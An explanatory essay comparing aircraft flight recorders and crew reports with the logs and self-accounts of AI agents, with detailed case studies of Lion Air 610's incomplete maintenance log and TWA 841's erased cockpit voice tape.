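# Flight recorders and crew reports as a precedent for records of AI agents

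## How aircraft are recorded and how crews report

A flight recorder stores information about a flight for investigators to use after an accident. Large airliners carry two. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the positions of the controls, and the cockpit voice recorder stores speech and other sounds in the cockpit. Journalists have called both "black boxes" since the 1960s, although manufacturers paint them bright orange so that searchers can find them in wreckage. Engineers and policy researchers have borrowed the name for recorders that would do a similar job in cars, robots and AI systems.

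Recorders supply only part of what investigators know about a flight. Pilots also note defects in the aircraft's log, file reports about things that went wrong, and answer investigators' questions. A recorder produces an automatic record, which is evidence that equipment or software captures without anyone deciding what to write down. A pilot gives an account, which is a person's own words about what happened and why. A recorder stores only the quantities its designers chose, and only while it has power. A pilot can explain a decision, but does so from memory and chooses what to mention.

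### What the recorders store

The simplest flight data recorders store five things: pressure altitude, airspeed, magnetic heading, vertical acceleration, and when a pilot presses the button to transmit by radio. These five have been the basic requirement since the 1960s, according to *Black box flight recorders*, a fact sheet from Australia's transport accident investigators, the ATSB. The legal minimum for modern aircraft is now 88 parameters. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020) reports that a new Boeing 737-800 records over 1,500 and an Airbus A380 over 2,800.

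Flight recorders take more frequent readings of quantities that can change quickly. One US specification for airliners, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 121*, requires one altitude reading a second but eight readings of vertical acceleration, because a gust or a hard landing is over in a fraction of a second. For commuter and charter aircraft, eCFR's *Appendix B to Part 135* requires four readings of vertical acceleration a second. A change that happens and reverses between two readings may leave no trace.

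The choice of parameters matters just as much, and regulators have sometimes learned this from a crash. Two Boeing 737s, United Airlines flight 585 and USAir flight 427, crashed in the 1990s with recorders that stored neither the pilots' rudder commands nor the rudder's movement. Investigators therefore had no direct way to tell a pilot's mistake from a mechanical fault. According to *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, then asked for recorders that store both the crew's control inputs and the control surfaces' response. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, agreed in 1997, though on a slower timetable than the NTSB wanted.

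The cockpit voice recorder has four channels. Three record the headset microphones and radio traffic of the captain, the co-pilot and any other crew member. The fourth records a microphone in the cockpit itself, usually on the overhead panel between the pilots. Much of its value comes from incidental sounds, such as engine noise, rushing air, warning tones, the landing gear coming down and the click of a switch. The ATSB thinks "cockpit audio recorder" would be a better name. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, investigators can often use these sounds to work out engine speed, the failure of a system or the time of an event. In one American accident, they analysed the pitch of the engine noise and found that the engines were not at the high thrust the pilots believed they had. The voice recorder and the flight data recorder both overwrite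 their oldest data. The flight data recorder keeps about 25 hours of measurements, but on many aircraft the voice recorder keeps only two hours of sound.

A flight recorder needs to protect only its memory in a crash. Under the current international standard, ED-112A, the memory must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, a steady crushing load of 5,000 pounds, a fire of 1,100 °C for an hour, a slower fire of 260 °C for ten hours, and the pressure 20,000 feet under the sea for 30 days. The impact corresponds to stopping from 270 knots within 45 centimetres. The NTSB lists only 30 minutes for the hotter fire, the same figure as in the first American standard of the 1950s. Smithsonian magazine's *Thinking Outside the Black Box* describes how engineers at the manufacturer L3 test a recorder. They fire it at a wall from an air cannon, drop a 500-pound weight with a quarter-inch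 steel pin onto it from ten feet, crush it, burn it, bake it and put it under pressure, then take it apart and try to read the memory.

Recorders often exceed the standard. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers took nearly two years to find its recorders, but investigators could still read them. When the casing or electronics are wrecked, technicians move the memory unit into an undamaged recorder of the same model. If the unit is too damaged for that, they read the memory chips one at a time and piece the data together with the manufacturer's help.

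Loss of electrical power has been a harder weakness to fix. Swissair flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 after the crew reported smoke, and all 229 people aboard died. Both recorders had stopped nearly six minutes before the impact, so they held nothing from the part of the flight investigators most needed to understand. In response, American and Canadian investigators asked for voice recorders with their own ten-minute power supply.

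### How recorders became compulsory

By the early 1940s, after a run of airline accidents, American regulators wanted a crash-proof recorder, but nobody could supply one. The Civil Aeronautics Board wrote a requirement, postponed it three times and withdrew it in 1944. A second requirement, in 1947, lasted a year. The first lasting rule came in 1957 and covered airliners over 12,500 pounds that flew above 25,000 feet. It gave airlines until July 1958 to fit a device recording altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time. The recorders of that period scratched these values onto metal foil that moved at six inches an hour, so the last minute of a flight took up a tenth of an inch. Investigators read it through a microscope, which Grossi notes took a good deal of interpretation.

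None of these machines stored voices. The idea of recording them is usually credited to David Warren, a fuel scientist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, who in 1953 was helping to investigate the loss of a Comet, the first jet airliner. Warren had seen a miniature voice recorder at a trade show, and he reasoned that if a passenger had been carrying one and searchers had found it, the recording might have revealed the cause. He proposed the device in a 1954 report, built a prototype in 1956, and by 1958 had a version that stored voices and instrument readings together on a reusable magnetic medium, which made it practical for everyday flights. Aviation authorities took little notice until the secretary of Britain's Air Registration Board saw the device in Melbourne in 1958 and arranged a demonstration in the United Kingdom. Others were working on the same problem, including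 James Ryan, who filed a patent for a flight recorder in the United States in 1953.

In June 1960, a Fokker F27 crashed while landing at Mackay in Queensland, Australia, killing 29 people. The board of inquiry could not establish the cause and recommended flight recorders for all airliners. The government acted on the recommendation the following year, making Australia one of the first countries to require them. The United States required voice recorders on turbine-powered airliners from July 1966 and on large pressurised piston aircraft from January 1967.

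Over the next three decades, the NTSB and its predecessor repeatedly asked for recorders that stored more data, but the FAA mostly refused because of the cost. Crash protection improved sooner. Airlines had installed many early recorders in the cockpit or the wheel well, where crashes destroyed them, so in the 1960s the FAA ordered them moved as far back in the aircraft as practical and raised the impact test from 100 g to 1,000 g. Today the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, requires both recorders on large commercial aircraft.

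### What crews write and say

The most routine crew report is an entry in the maintenance log, which records the aircraft's defects and which many airlines now keep electronically. The captain is responsible for the log and must report known or suspected defects to the airline at the end of a flight under Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind most international aviation rules. For each entry, engineers write down what they tested or replaced, or defer the repair if the rules allow it, and sign. The next crew reads the page before accepting the aircraft. Log entries are short and technical because pilots write them for mechanics, who need to know which part to look at. An entry usually describes a symptom and seldom explains what the crew thought was happening or how they coped, since mechanics rarely need to know that.

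A mandatory occurrence report goes to the aviation authority, and the law decides which events require one. Engine failures, fires and near collisions are typical. In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires the captain, or the next crew member in the chain of command if the captain cannot, to report within 72 hours. The duty also covers air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, among others. In the United States, the airline must notify the NTSB immediately of an accident or of certain serious incidents. After an accident, it has ten days to file a written report, and each crew member who is physically able must attach a statement of the facts as that person saw them.

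The third kind of account is the interview, in which investigators, not the crew, start the process and choose the subject. They already know how the flight ended, and they can press on points that a pilot might not have thought to write down. Interviews normally take place within days, before the pilot's memory fades or mixes with what they have since read and heard. In the United States, a pilot may bring a representative, often from the union, and the NTSB can compel testimony by subpoena.

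Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can file voluntary reports about mistakes or hazards, often ones that caused no damage and that no authority would otherwise have heard of. The reports go to confidential programmes that protect the sender, such as the one NASA runs in the United States. Voluntary reports are the accounts most likely to include an admission, for instance that the writer misread a chart and noticed just in time. They are also the hardest to check, since there may be no investigation or recording to compare them with. ICAO added voluntary reporting and a non-punitive environment to its accident rules in 2001, in the same amendment that tightened the rules on mandatory reports.

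### An investigation under Annex 13

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention governs what happens after an accident. Its current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and adds, "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." States must therefore keep the investigation separate from any court or disciplinary case, and naming a cause does not assign fault. Investigators may not publish the names of the people involved, and the state may not release those people's statements for use outside the investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

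Pilots' statements to investigators are protected because pilots will say less if their words are used in prosecutions. But a prosecutor can still run a separate case about the same crash, and a court can sometimes obtain the statements. ICAO only recommends that states consider keeping the final report out of trials over blame.

The country where an accident happens either leads the investigation, through an authority independent of its aviation regulator, or delegates it to another country. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each send a representative. Thormodsson (2026), in *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section*, reports that recent accidents linked to suspected unlawful interference raised doubts about whether investigators could work freely. An amendment that takes effect in November 2028 is meant to help, partly by encouraging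 countries to delegate such cases or invite outside observers.

Investigators first secure the recorders, which only qualified people may handle. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019) describes the procedure. If the aircraft still has power, the voice recorder may still be running and overwriting its recording of the accident, so the lead investigator tries to have someone pull its circuit breaker as soon as possible. Nobody plays the recording at the scene. A recorder recovered from water travels to the laboratory in water so that it doesn't dry out. Staff also collect any phone, camera or tablet that may have captured sound in the cockpit.

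Investigators next read out the recorders, which Annex 13 requires them to do without delay. A country without a suitable laboratory uses another country's. ICAO does not consider airlines' replay equipment good enough. For the voice recording, NTSB specialists first make a complete, unfiltered copy. They then convene a group that typically includes the FAA, the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, with at least one pilot qualified on the aircraft type. The group listens to the whole recording once without stopping and then writes a transcript.

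Members of the group that transcribes the cockpit voice recording may write down words and sounds but no interpretation. A noise goes into the transcript as a "sound similar to" something, and only if a listener could identify it without knowing the context. When members hear different things, the transcript may record the disagreement. The crew of the accident flight may not take part, which keeps their memory of the flight out of the transcript.

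The two recorders keep separate time, so investigators have to align them. They can do this with the radio button, one of the five basic measurements. Suppose the data recorder shows the captain pressing it at 4,210 seconds on its own clock, and the captain's call begins 6,930 seconds into the audio. Subtracting the difference, 2,720 seconds, from the audio time of any sound places it on the same timeline as the measurements. A second call, later in the flight, shows whether either clock ran fast or slow. Air traffic control recordings carry time codes and supply the local time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix M to Part 121* (2012) requires the recorded flight data to agree in time to within one second, but some questions require more precision. An investigator may need to distinguish fractions of a second to tell whether a pilot pulled back before a warning sounded or because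 of it. The NTSB (2006) has published a mathematical method for the alignment, cross-correlation, which slides one series of events along the other until they fit best.

Investigators interview surviving crew members, and Annex 13 recommends a medical examination where appropriate. If the pilots died, the state must arrange complete autopsies. Good interviewers let a pilot describe the whole flight without interruption before they ask about details. They also have reason to hear this account before the pilot sees the recorded data, because afterwards even the pilot can't easily tell what they remember from what they read.

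Investigators put the evidence from both recorders, radar, air traffic control, witnesses and the wreckage on one timeline so they can check the sources against one another. Sometimes one source shows that what everyone would have assumed is wrong. After Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart over California in 2014, cockpit video showed that the co-pilot had been too early in releasing the mechanism that rotates the rear of the wings. John DeLisi of the NTSB told Smithsonian magazine that without the video, any pilot his team asked would have denied that a colleague could do such a thing, so the team would have examined every part for a structural flaw and found nothing.

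Airliners still have no cameras recording the cockpit. The NTSB has asked for them since 2000, but the FAA has declined and pilots object to the intrusion. Video could also give investigators more to interpret. Doug Moss, an airline pilot who teaches human factors, notes that it might show a foot on a rudder pedal without showing whether the foot was pushing the pedal or the pedal was pushing the foot.

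The final report has separate parts for facts, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations, and the analysis may draw only on facts already set out in the factual part. The countries involved have 30 days to comment on a draft, or 60 if they ask. The investigating country either amends the report or, if the commenting country wishes, appends the comments. Investigators should publish the report within twelve months of the accident if possible. Otherwise, they must publish a progress statement on every anniversary.

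### The records an AI agent leaves

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Like a flight, its work can leave both automatic records and first-hand accounts. The software around the model can keep an action log, which automatically records the agent's inputs, tool calls, tool results and outputs. Like a flight data recorder, the log holds only what its designers arranged to capture. The agent's own account is the summary or explanation it gives of its work, during the task or afterwards, and is closer to a pilot's log entry or interview. Many models also produce a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do, before it acts or answers. The nearest equivalent in aviation, though not an exact one, is the pilots' talk on the voice recorder, which equipment captures automatically although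 the words are the crew's own. But pilots talk mainly to coordinate with each other, whereas a model writes its trace as part of working out the answer.

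## Lion Air, 2018: a pilot's log entry that left out the stall warning

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on the morning of 29 October 2018, eleven minutes after taking off from Jakarta. All 189 people aboard died. The evening before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar, on Bali, with the same fault, and had managed to control it. After landing, the captain wrote a maintenance log entry that left out the stall warning, which had run from take-off to landing, and the switches he had used to regain control. The flight data recorder held evidence of both, but nobody read it until after the crash. The main source on the two flights is the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

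### The replacement sensor

The fault was in an angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the side of the nose that turns to line up with the air flowing past. It measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The 737 MAX has one sensor on each side. Its computers use the sensors' readings to trigger stall warnings and to correct the airspeed and altitude on the pilots' displays, so one faulty sensor can cause a false stall warning and wrong airspeed and altitude readings at the same time.

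Lion Air's trouble began with a different fault, in the original left sensor. A wire inside it lost contact in the cold, and on four of six flights from 26 October, warning flags replaced the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. Engineers in Manado and Denpasar reset the equipment, tested it and released the aircraft, but the flags came back. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar decided to replace the sensor, but the station had no spare, so the aircraft waited until one arrived that evening.

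The replacement sensor read 21 degrees too high. Xtra Aerospace, a repair firm in Florida, had overhauled it in 2017. American investigators later showed at the firm's workshop that a technician could have caused the error by leaving a switch on a calibration instrument in the wrong position. That mistake would give the sensor a constant offset that the final tests would not reveal.

The installation test in Denpasar should have caught the error. An engineer who fits a new sensor has to push the vane to its upper stop, centre and lower stop, and check the reading each time. When Boeing and the NTSB tried this with a sensor deliberately set about 33 degrees out, it read almost 32 degrees too low at the centre position. The Denpasar engineer told investigators that the test had gone well, but had not written down the readings, which the maintenance company's procedures required. The engineer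 also supplied photographs, but one showed the captain's display before the new sensor had arrived, and others showed test equipment on a different aircraft. KNKT could not establish that the sensor had passed the test.

### Ninety-six minutes of stall warning

Before departure the engineer told the captain about the warning flags and the new sensor, and the captain passed this on to his crew. An off-duty first officer qualified on the 737 MAX sat in the spare cockpit seat. The flight took off at about 22:20 with 182 passengers.

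The captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of an approaching stall, started as the aircraft left the ground and ran for about 96 minutes, until landing. At around 400 feet the captain noticed a message that the two pilots' airspeed displays disagreed. He handed control to the first officer, compared both displays with the standby instrument and concluded that his own was wrong.

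Once the crew had retracted the flaps and the autopilot had disconnected, the nose began to drop. MCAS, flight-control software that relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, was tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down because the sensor's reading was too high. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and Lion Air's crews had no training on it. The off-duty pilot warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer trimmed the nose up, but MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds after he stopped, and he found the control column too heavy to hold back.

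After the trim moved nose-down a third time, the captain decided that he had a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the horizontal tail moves without a pilot's command. He used the cut-out switches to remove power from the trim motor, and the movement stopped. When he turned the power back on a few minutes later, the nose-down trim returned almost at once. He cut the power again, and the crew adjusted the trim with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

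The captain had already made an urgency call to air traffic control, about five minutes after take-off, and the off-duty pilot asked whether they should turn back. The captain decided to continue to Jakarta. The aircraft was controllable, the weather was good, and none of the three checklists he had used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. KNKT called the decision highly unusual. Boeing knew of 27 cases since 2001 in which a 737's stick shaker went off during or shortly after take-off. In 21 of them the crew returned or diverted, and five crews, including this one, continued to their destination.

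### What the captain reported

The aircraft landed in Jakarta at 22:56 local time. The captain spoke to an engineer and wrote two entries in the log: "IAS and ALT Disagree shown after take-off" and "FEEL DIFF PRESS light illuminated". The first entry means that the captain's and first officer's displays of indicated airspeed (IAS) and altitude (ALT) differed by more than a set amount. The light in the second concerns the system that adjusts how heavy the control column feels. The entries were accurate, and the false sensor reading had caused all three faults.

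The captain didn't mention the stick shaker because he thought the faults he had listed had caused it, but the sensor had set off both the stick shaker and the other warnings. He also omitted the runaway stabiliser, the use of the cut-out switches and the manual trimming, which KNKT attributes to the same incomplete understanding of how the faults were connected. Everything he listed had appeared as a message or a light, whereas a pilot feels or sees a shaking control column and a moving tail, with no fault message to copy into the log. Lion Air's manual required captains to record every defect, but it did not tell them to report the use of a guarded switch such as the cut-out. The crew also moved the switches back to normal after landing, which removed a clue that an engineer might have noticed.

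He showed no sign of wanting to hide what had happened. In the early hours he also filed an electronic report to the airline, which described the unreliable airspeed, the altitude disagreement and the handover to the first officer. It mentioned the trim too: "STS also running to the wrong direction, suspected because of speed difference". STS is the speed trim system, of which MCAS was a part. He had therefore reported the most dangerous symptom, but his explanation made it look like a side effect of a faulty airspeed reading. He named the checklists for unreliable airspeed and altitude disagreement, but not the one for a runaway stabiliser.

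| | Flight data recorder | Maintenance log | Electronic report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed displays disagree | Yes, by about 15 knots on average | Yes | Yes |
| Altitude displays disagree | Yes, by about 1,000 feet on average | Yes | Yes |
| FEEL DIFF PRESS light | Does not store this light | Yes | No |
| Stick shaker | Yes, for the whole flight | No | No |
| Automatic nose-down trim | Yes, repeatedly | No | Yes, as speed trim running the wrong way |
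| Cut-out switches | Only indirectly | No | No |
| 21-degree difference between sensors | Yes | No | No |

Investigators had to infer from the recorder's data that the crew had used the cut-out switches. At two points in the flight, the computer commanded nose-down trim but the tail did not move, which meant that the motor had no power.

Lion Air's safety department assessed reports from 08:30 to 17:30, Monday to Friday, and acknowledged the captain's report at about 08:30 on Monday, two hours after the crash. The captain also contacted the airline's on-call manager, the duty management pilot, through a company messaging group. The manager, who was in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, took the event for an everyday technical problem and neither asked the captain for details nor contacted the safety department. According to KNKT, the flight met the definition of a serious incident, which KNKT would have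 had to investigate, but nothing in the captain's report prompted the manager to treat it as one.

### What happened overnight

The engineer in Jakarta worked from the log. The engineer flushed the equipment that senses air pressure on the captain's side to fix the altitude disagreement, and it passed a test. The engineer then cleaned an electrical connector to fix the warning light, and that test also succeeded. At 02:30 the engineer released the aircraft for its morning flight.

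The engineer had skipped a required leak test, but following the procedures for airspeed and altitude disagreements in full would not have found the fault. Both called for a visual inspection of the angle-of-attack sensors but not a measurement of their readings, and this sensor looked normal. The procedure for a different message, AOA DISAGREE, did lead to that measurement.

The 737 MAX should have displayed that message on both flights. Boeing had specified it as standard equipment, to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for ten seconds. But the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display of the angle itself, which Lion Air and about four-fifths of other airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a software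 update in 2020. KNKT thinks that if the message had appeared, the captain would most likely have written it in the log, and the procedure for it would then have led the engineer to the faulty sensor.

A fuller log entry might have done the same. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, judged that the omissions may have been crucial. An engineer who knew that the stick shaker had run all the way from Denpasar would have had good reason to suspect the sensor that drives it, especially since a colleague had replaced that sensor a few hours earlier. But the engineer might still have followed the procedures for the two disagreement messages and stopped when the tests passed.

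The aircraft's onboard maintenance function also stored fault messages automatically for engineers. The Jakarta engineer looked at it but did not write down what it showed. The maintenance company had last downloaded its data on 25 October, a day before the trouble began, and Lion Air's maintenance programme for the 737 MAX did not include the download. Staff relied on the written log alone to monitor the fleet's faults from day to day, and that log was already incomplete. KNKT found that it contained two reports of the original sensor's fault from 26 and 27 October, while the flight data recorder showed three occurrences. The missing entry made it harder for staff to recognise that the problem was repeating.

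Even if someone had studied the maintenance record, they might not have found the problem with the new sensor. The computers check whether a sensor's signal has failed. The old sensor's signal did fail, so the pilots saw flags. The new sensor sent a steady but wrong signal, and the flight data recorder shows no fault flag for it on either flight.

An engineer could have found the error quickly by plotting the recorder's data from the two sensors, which were 21 degrees apart throughout the flight from Denpasar but had agreed on the flights before it. Nobody took the data from the recorder overnight. Airlines that routinely read flight data do so to find patterns across many flights, and that process is too slow for deciding whether one aircraft should leave in the morning.

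### Flight 610

As the next crew prepared for departure, the voice recorder captured them discussing the weather, the taxi route and a defective radio navigation aid, but not the faults in the log. KNKT takes this to suggest that they may not have known about the faults. But they could have read the log without talking about it. If they did read it, they saw three faults with repairs signed off, and nothing about a stick shaker, a moving tail or the cut-out switches.

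The stick shaker started as they took off at 06:20. The captain told the first officer to do the first steps for unreliable airspeed, which pilots are supposed to know by heart. The first officer did not do them, and took nearly four minutes to begin reading the right checklist aloud. The crew reported a flight control problem but did not declare an emergency, and controllers then gave them eight heading changes.

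With the flaps up, MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Over the last six and a half minutes, the recorder stored at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up corrections by the pilots. The captain's corrections were long enough to keep the aircraft near 5,000 feet. At 06:30:48 he asked the first officer to take over, without telling him how much trimming it needed. The first officer's corrections were too short. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft dived at more than 10,000 feet a minute, and the data ended at 06:31:54. The tail kept responding to the trim motor, which shows that neither pilot had used the cut-out switches.

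### Why the recorder alone was not enough

The flight data recorder is a more reliable source than the captain for the physical facts of the flight from Denpasar, because his two reports left out most of what mattered. But staff need a reason to open a recorder, and that night only a person's report could have given them one. If the captain had reported a continuous stall warning and a runaway stabiliser, he would have been describing a serious incident, and investigators would have had grounds to read the data.

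The flight data recorder also stored the left sensor's false readings, which on their own would suggest an aircraft close to stalling. Investigators could tell that they were wrong by comparing them with the right sensor's readings and the rest of the flight. They also needed the captain to explain why he had continued to Jakarta and why he had left out the stick shaker. They could not use the voice recorder to answer either question, because its two hours of sound covered only the morning of the crash.

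Many of the causes did not appear in the flight recorders or the crew reports. KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. The first officer's training files repeatedly mentioned weaknesses in his handling of the aircraft, which Lion Air's policy was to address through briefings or rehearsal. The airline's safety course left little time to teach employees how to recognise hazards, which KNKT thought might help to explain the captain's incomplete reports.

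Reading the recorder did not prevent a second accident either. Searchers recovered its memory on 1 November 2018 but did not find the voice recorder until January. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), a preliminary report published in November, already described the disagreeing sensors, the stick shaker and the automatic trim on both flights. That month, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to respond to such a fault with the runaway stabiliser procedure, but left MCAS in service. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had a false angle-of-attack reading shortly after take-off, followed by repeated nose-down trim. Its crew moved the switches to cut-out but found that the manual trim did not work, and the aircraft crashed.

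## TWA 841 and Air Canada 759: investigations without the voice recording

As with Lion Air's flight from Denpasar, investigators often have no cockpit sound from an event when the crew lands safely, because the voice recorder keeps running and overwrites it. In 1979 and 2017, American investigators had no recording of what the pilots had said to each other, so they relied on flight data and the pilots' own accounts to reconstruct what the crews had done. In the 1979 case, the data and the pilots' accounts conflicted.

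### The dive over Michigan

On the night of 4 April 1979, TWA flight 841, a Boeing 727 with 89 people aboard, was cruising at 39,000 feet from New York to Minneapolis. Near Saginaw, Michigan, it rolled to the right, turned over completely twice and fell to about 5,000 feet in 63 seconds. Captain Harvey Gibson regained control and landed in Detroit 43 minutes after the dive began. Eight passengers had minor injuries. The aircraft had lost one of its slats, which are panels along the front edge of the wing that pilots extend for extra lift at take-off and landing. TWA's handbook did not allow crews to extend them above 25,000 feet.

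According to the NTSB's *Aviation Accident Report* (1981), Gibson testified that everything had been normal until he felt a buzzing while sorting maps with the autopilot on. Within seconds it grew into a light shaking. The autopilot was steering left, but the aircraft was banking 20 to 30 degrees to the right. He switched the autopilot off, turned the control wheel almost fully left and added left rudder, but the roll continued. He closed the throttles and extended the speed brakes, which had no effect. At about 15,000 feet he called for the landing gear. The crew heard a noise like an explosion, and soon afterwards he could level the wings.

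The first officer had been calculating the aircraft's groundspeed and the flight engineer had been facing his own panel, so neither could describe how the roll began. All three men denied moving any control that would have extended the flaps or slats.

The flight data recorder was the early foil type, which recorded only altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration. It did not record the facts in dispute, which were the bank angle, the positions of the controls, and whether the flaps and slats were out.

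Of the 30 minutes of tape in the voice recorder, 21 were blank and the other nine contained only the crew's conversation on the ground in Detroit. A button in the cockpit could erase the whole tape, but only when the aircraft was on the ground with the parking brake set. Gibson said he usually pressed it after a flight so that nobody could misuse the conversations, but could not remember doing so that night. The other two in the cockpit said they had not pressed it and had not seen him press it. The NTSB tested the recorder in the aircraft, found no fault and concluded that Gibson had erased the tape.

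Even an intact tape would have missed the start of the dive, because it held only 30 minutes of sound and the crew landed 43 minutes later. The NTSB acknowledged this but thought that a recording of the 25 minutes or more before landing could still have contained clues to the cause and might have refreshed the crew's memories.

### How the NTSB reached its finding

The NTSB concluded that the crew had extended the slats themselves. Investigators had no direct evidence of this, so they compared the recorder's four traces with tests and then eliminated other explanations.

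Investigators began with the missing slat, No. 7, on the right wing. Searchers found it in two pieces about seven miles north of Saginaw. Apart from two bolts broken by metal fatigue, investigators found nothing significantly wrong with the aircraft's systems. Boeing then ran 118 trials in a flight simulator. Extending slat 7 alone at 39,000 feet always rolled the simulated aircraft to the right. If the pilot waited 17 seconds or more before correcting, the simulator produced traces of airspeed, altitude and acceleration close to those on the flight recorder's foil. Simulations of other control faults did not produce similar traces.

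Investigators then had to explain why only one slat was out. On a 727, setting the flap lever to 2 degrees extends the flaps at the back of the wing slightly and brings out four slats, numbers 2, 3, 6 and 7. In October 1980 Boeing flew a similar 727 with those four slats extended at high altitude, and its airspeed fell by half a knot per second. Flight 841's recorder showed the same rate, with airspeed falling from 245 to 240 knots in the first ten seconds of shaking. The NTSB concluded that all four slats had come out and that three had gone back in.

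The NTSB then asked whether the slat could have come out by itself. Hydraulic pressure and a mechanical lock both hold a closed slat in place. Losing both would have lit warning lights, and the crew said they had seen none. At cruising speed, the air also pressed the slat shut with about 700 pounds of force. Searchers never found the front part of the actuator, the hydraulic device that moves the slat, so nobody could examine its piston. The NTSB judged a broken piston highly improbable, based on strength calculations and the lack of any such break in 36 million flight hours. Here the NTSB relied on the crew's testimony about the warning lights to reject their testimony about the flap controls.

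That left the crew, who the NTSB thought had probably tried to extend the flaps by 2 degrees without the slats to improve performance at altitude. On this theory, the slats came out as well, the crew retracted both, and slat 7 stuck because a broken bolt had left it misaligned and the airflow was now pulling it outward. The NTSB admitted that it could not determine conclusively why the crew would have done this. Its own flight test gave the supposed motive little support, since the 727 slowed very slightly with the flaps at 2 degrees and the slats in. But a crew could have believed in the technique even if it did not work.

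The NTSB also blamed Gibson for losing control after the slat had stuck, and that finding depended on knowing how far the aircraft had banked. Engineers worked out the bank angle from the recorded heading, because a 727's heading gyro gives a false reading when the aircraft banks or pitches, and they could calculate the error. At 21:47:45 the recorded heading jumped five degrees in half a second, too fast for a real turn under those conditions. The NTSB took the jump to be gyro error during a quick roll to the left, from 35 degrees of right bank to nearly level, and concluded that Gibson had briefly regained control. It thought he was probably distracted by the stuck slat when the aircraft began to roll right again two seconds later.

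Engineers first had to correct the heading trace, because worn parts in the recorder had made it run backwards in places. The gyro's error is the same for left and right banks, so the jump alone could not show which way the aircraft had been leaning. For the reconstruction, engineers took pitch and true heading from the simulations. The result matched the recorded heading almost exactly, and a separate calculation from acceleration, altitude and airspeed supported the bank angles up to 60 degrees. This is good evidence that a stuck slat could have produced the trace, but weaker evidence that it was the only possible cause.

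The flight test data also needed interpretation. When plotted, the test's traces resembled flight 841's only in the initial loss of speed and the size of the first vibrations. The test aircraft had a different autopilot and a maintenance switch in the wrong position, and the NTSB used simulations to argue that the traces would otherwise have matched much more closely. Under a microscope, both recordings showed vibrations of about six cycles per second, but neither recorder could register vibrations much faster than that, so the agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

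Francis McAdams, one of the three members who voted for the report, did so reluctantly. He was troubled that the NTSB had rejected sworn testimony without giving the crew a chance to answer the evidence against it. Gibson and his crew had first testified eight days after the accident, before any of the simulator or flight tests. When the NTSB questioned them again in 1980, it asked only where the flight engineer had been. McAdams also thought Gibson had reacted quickly and reasonably to the roll.

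### The crew's reply

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the pilots' union, argued that the aircraft had failed, a case David Learmount summarised in Flight International in the 1990s. One of the broken bolts had held the right outboard aileron, a hinged panel near the wing tip that helps the aircraft roll. According to ALPA, the loose aileron started the roll, a fault in the automatic rudder control made it worse, and Gibson recovered only when the lower rudder lost hydraulic power. It also said that the same aircraft had nearly gone out of control less than two years earlier.

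Both theories could explain why the plane recovered when it did. The explosive noise came when the crew lowered the landing gear at very high speed. Investigators later found damaged gear doors, a ruptured hydraulic line and a missing slat. The NTSB thought losing the slat had restored control, whereas ALPA thought losing the hydraulic fluid had. ALPA also cited Boeing's view that an extended slat would most likely have torn off early in the dive, at about 32,000 feet. If so, losing it could not explain a recovery near the bottom of the dive.

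The NTSB had considered parts of this explanation. In a simulator, pilots easily overcame false signals to the autopilot and to the yaw damper, which moves the rudder automatically. Investigators calculated that correcting for the loose aileron would have taken only about 13 of the 80 degrees of control wheel available. But they described these findings separately, and ALPA's theory depends on the two faults acting together.

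ALPA complained most strongly about the tape. It said that the NTSB had accused Gibson without properly checking how the erase mechanism behaved in a badly damaged aircraft, and that the resulting bias "fouled each phase of the investigation". The NTSB tested the recorder and found nothing wrong, and its main argument rests on the slat, the foil and the tests, not on the tape. But it wrote that the erasure was something "we cannot ignore", and that it had difficulty believing a captain would erase the tape out of habit after so narrow an escape. Investigators who thought he was hiding something might well have looked less hard for a mechanical fault, though it is unclear from the report whether they did. An intact tape could also have helped the crew, for instance if it had recorded them puzzling over the cause on the way to Detroit.

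Pilots have continued the argument. A retired 727 captain who represented TWA's Chicago pilots in the union, and who met the crew the next morning, defended them in Air Facts' *The NTSB Got It Wrong on TWA Flight 841* (2025). He found that their accounts agreed, and argued that flaps are loud when they extend, yet the NTSB had no testimony from anyone who heard them. Readers who had flown the 727 disagreed in the comments. One wrote that his crews at a Bolivian airline in 1978 had disabled the slats and used 2 degrees of flap to reach 39,000 feet. Another, who had flown for the same airline around then, could not remember anyone doing it. A former TWA engineering manager wrote that he had tried one degree of flap on the repaired aircraft and performance immediately worsened. These are memories from more than 40 years ago, and there is no recording to check them against.

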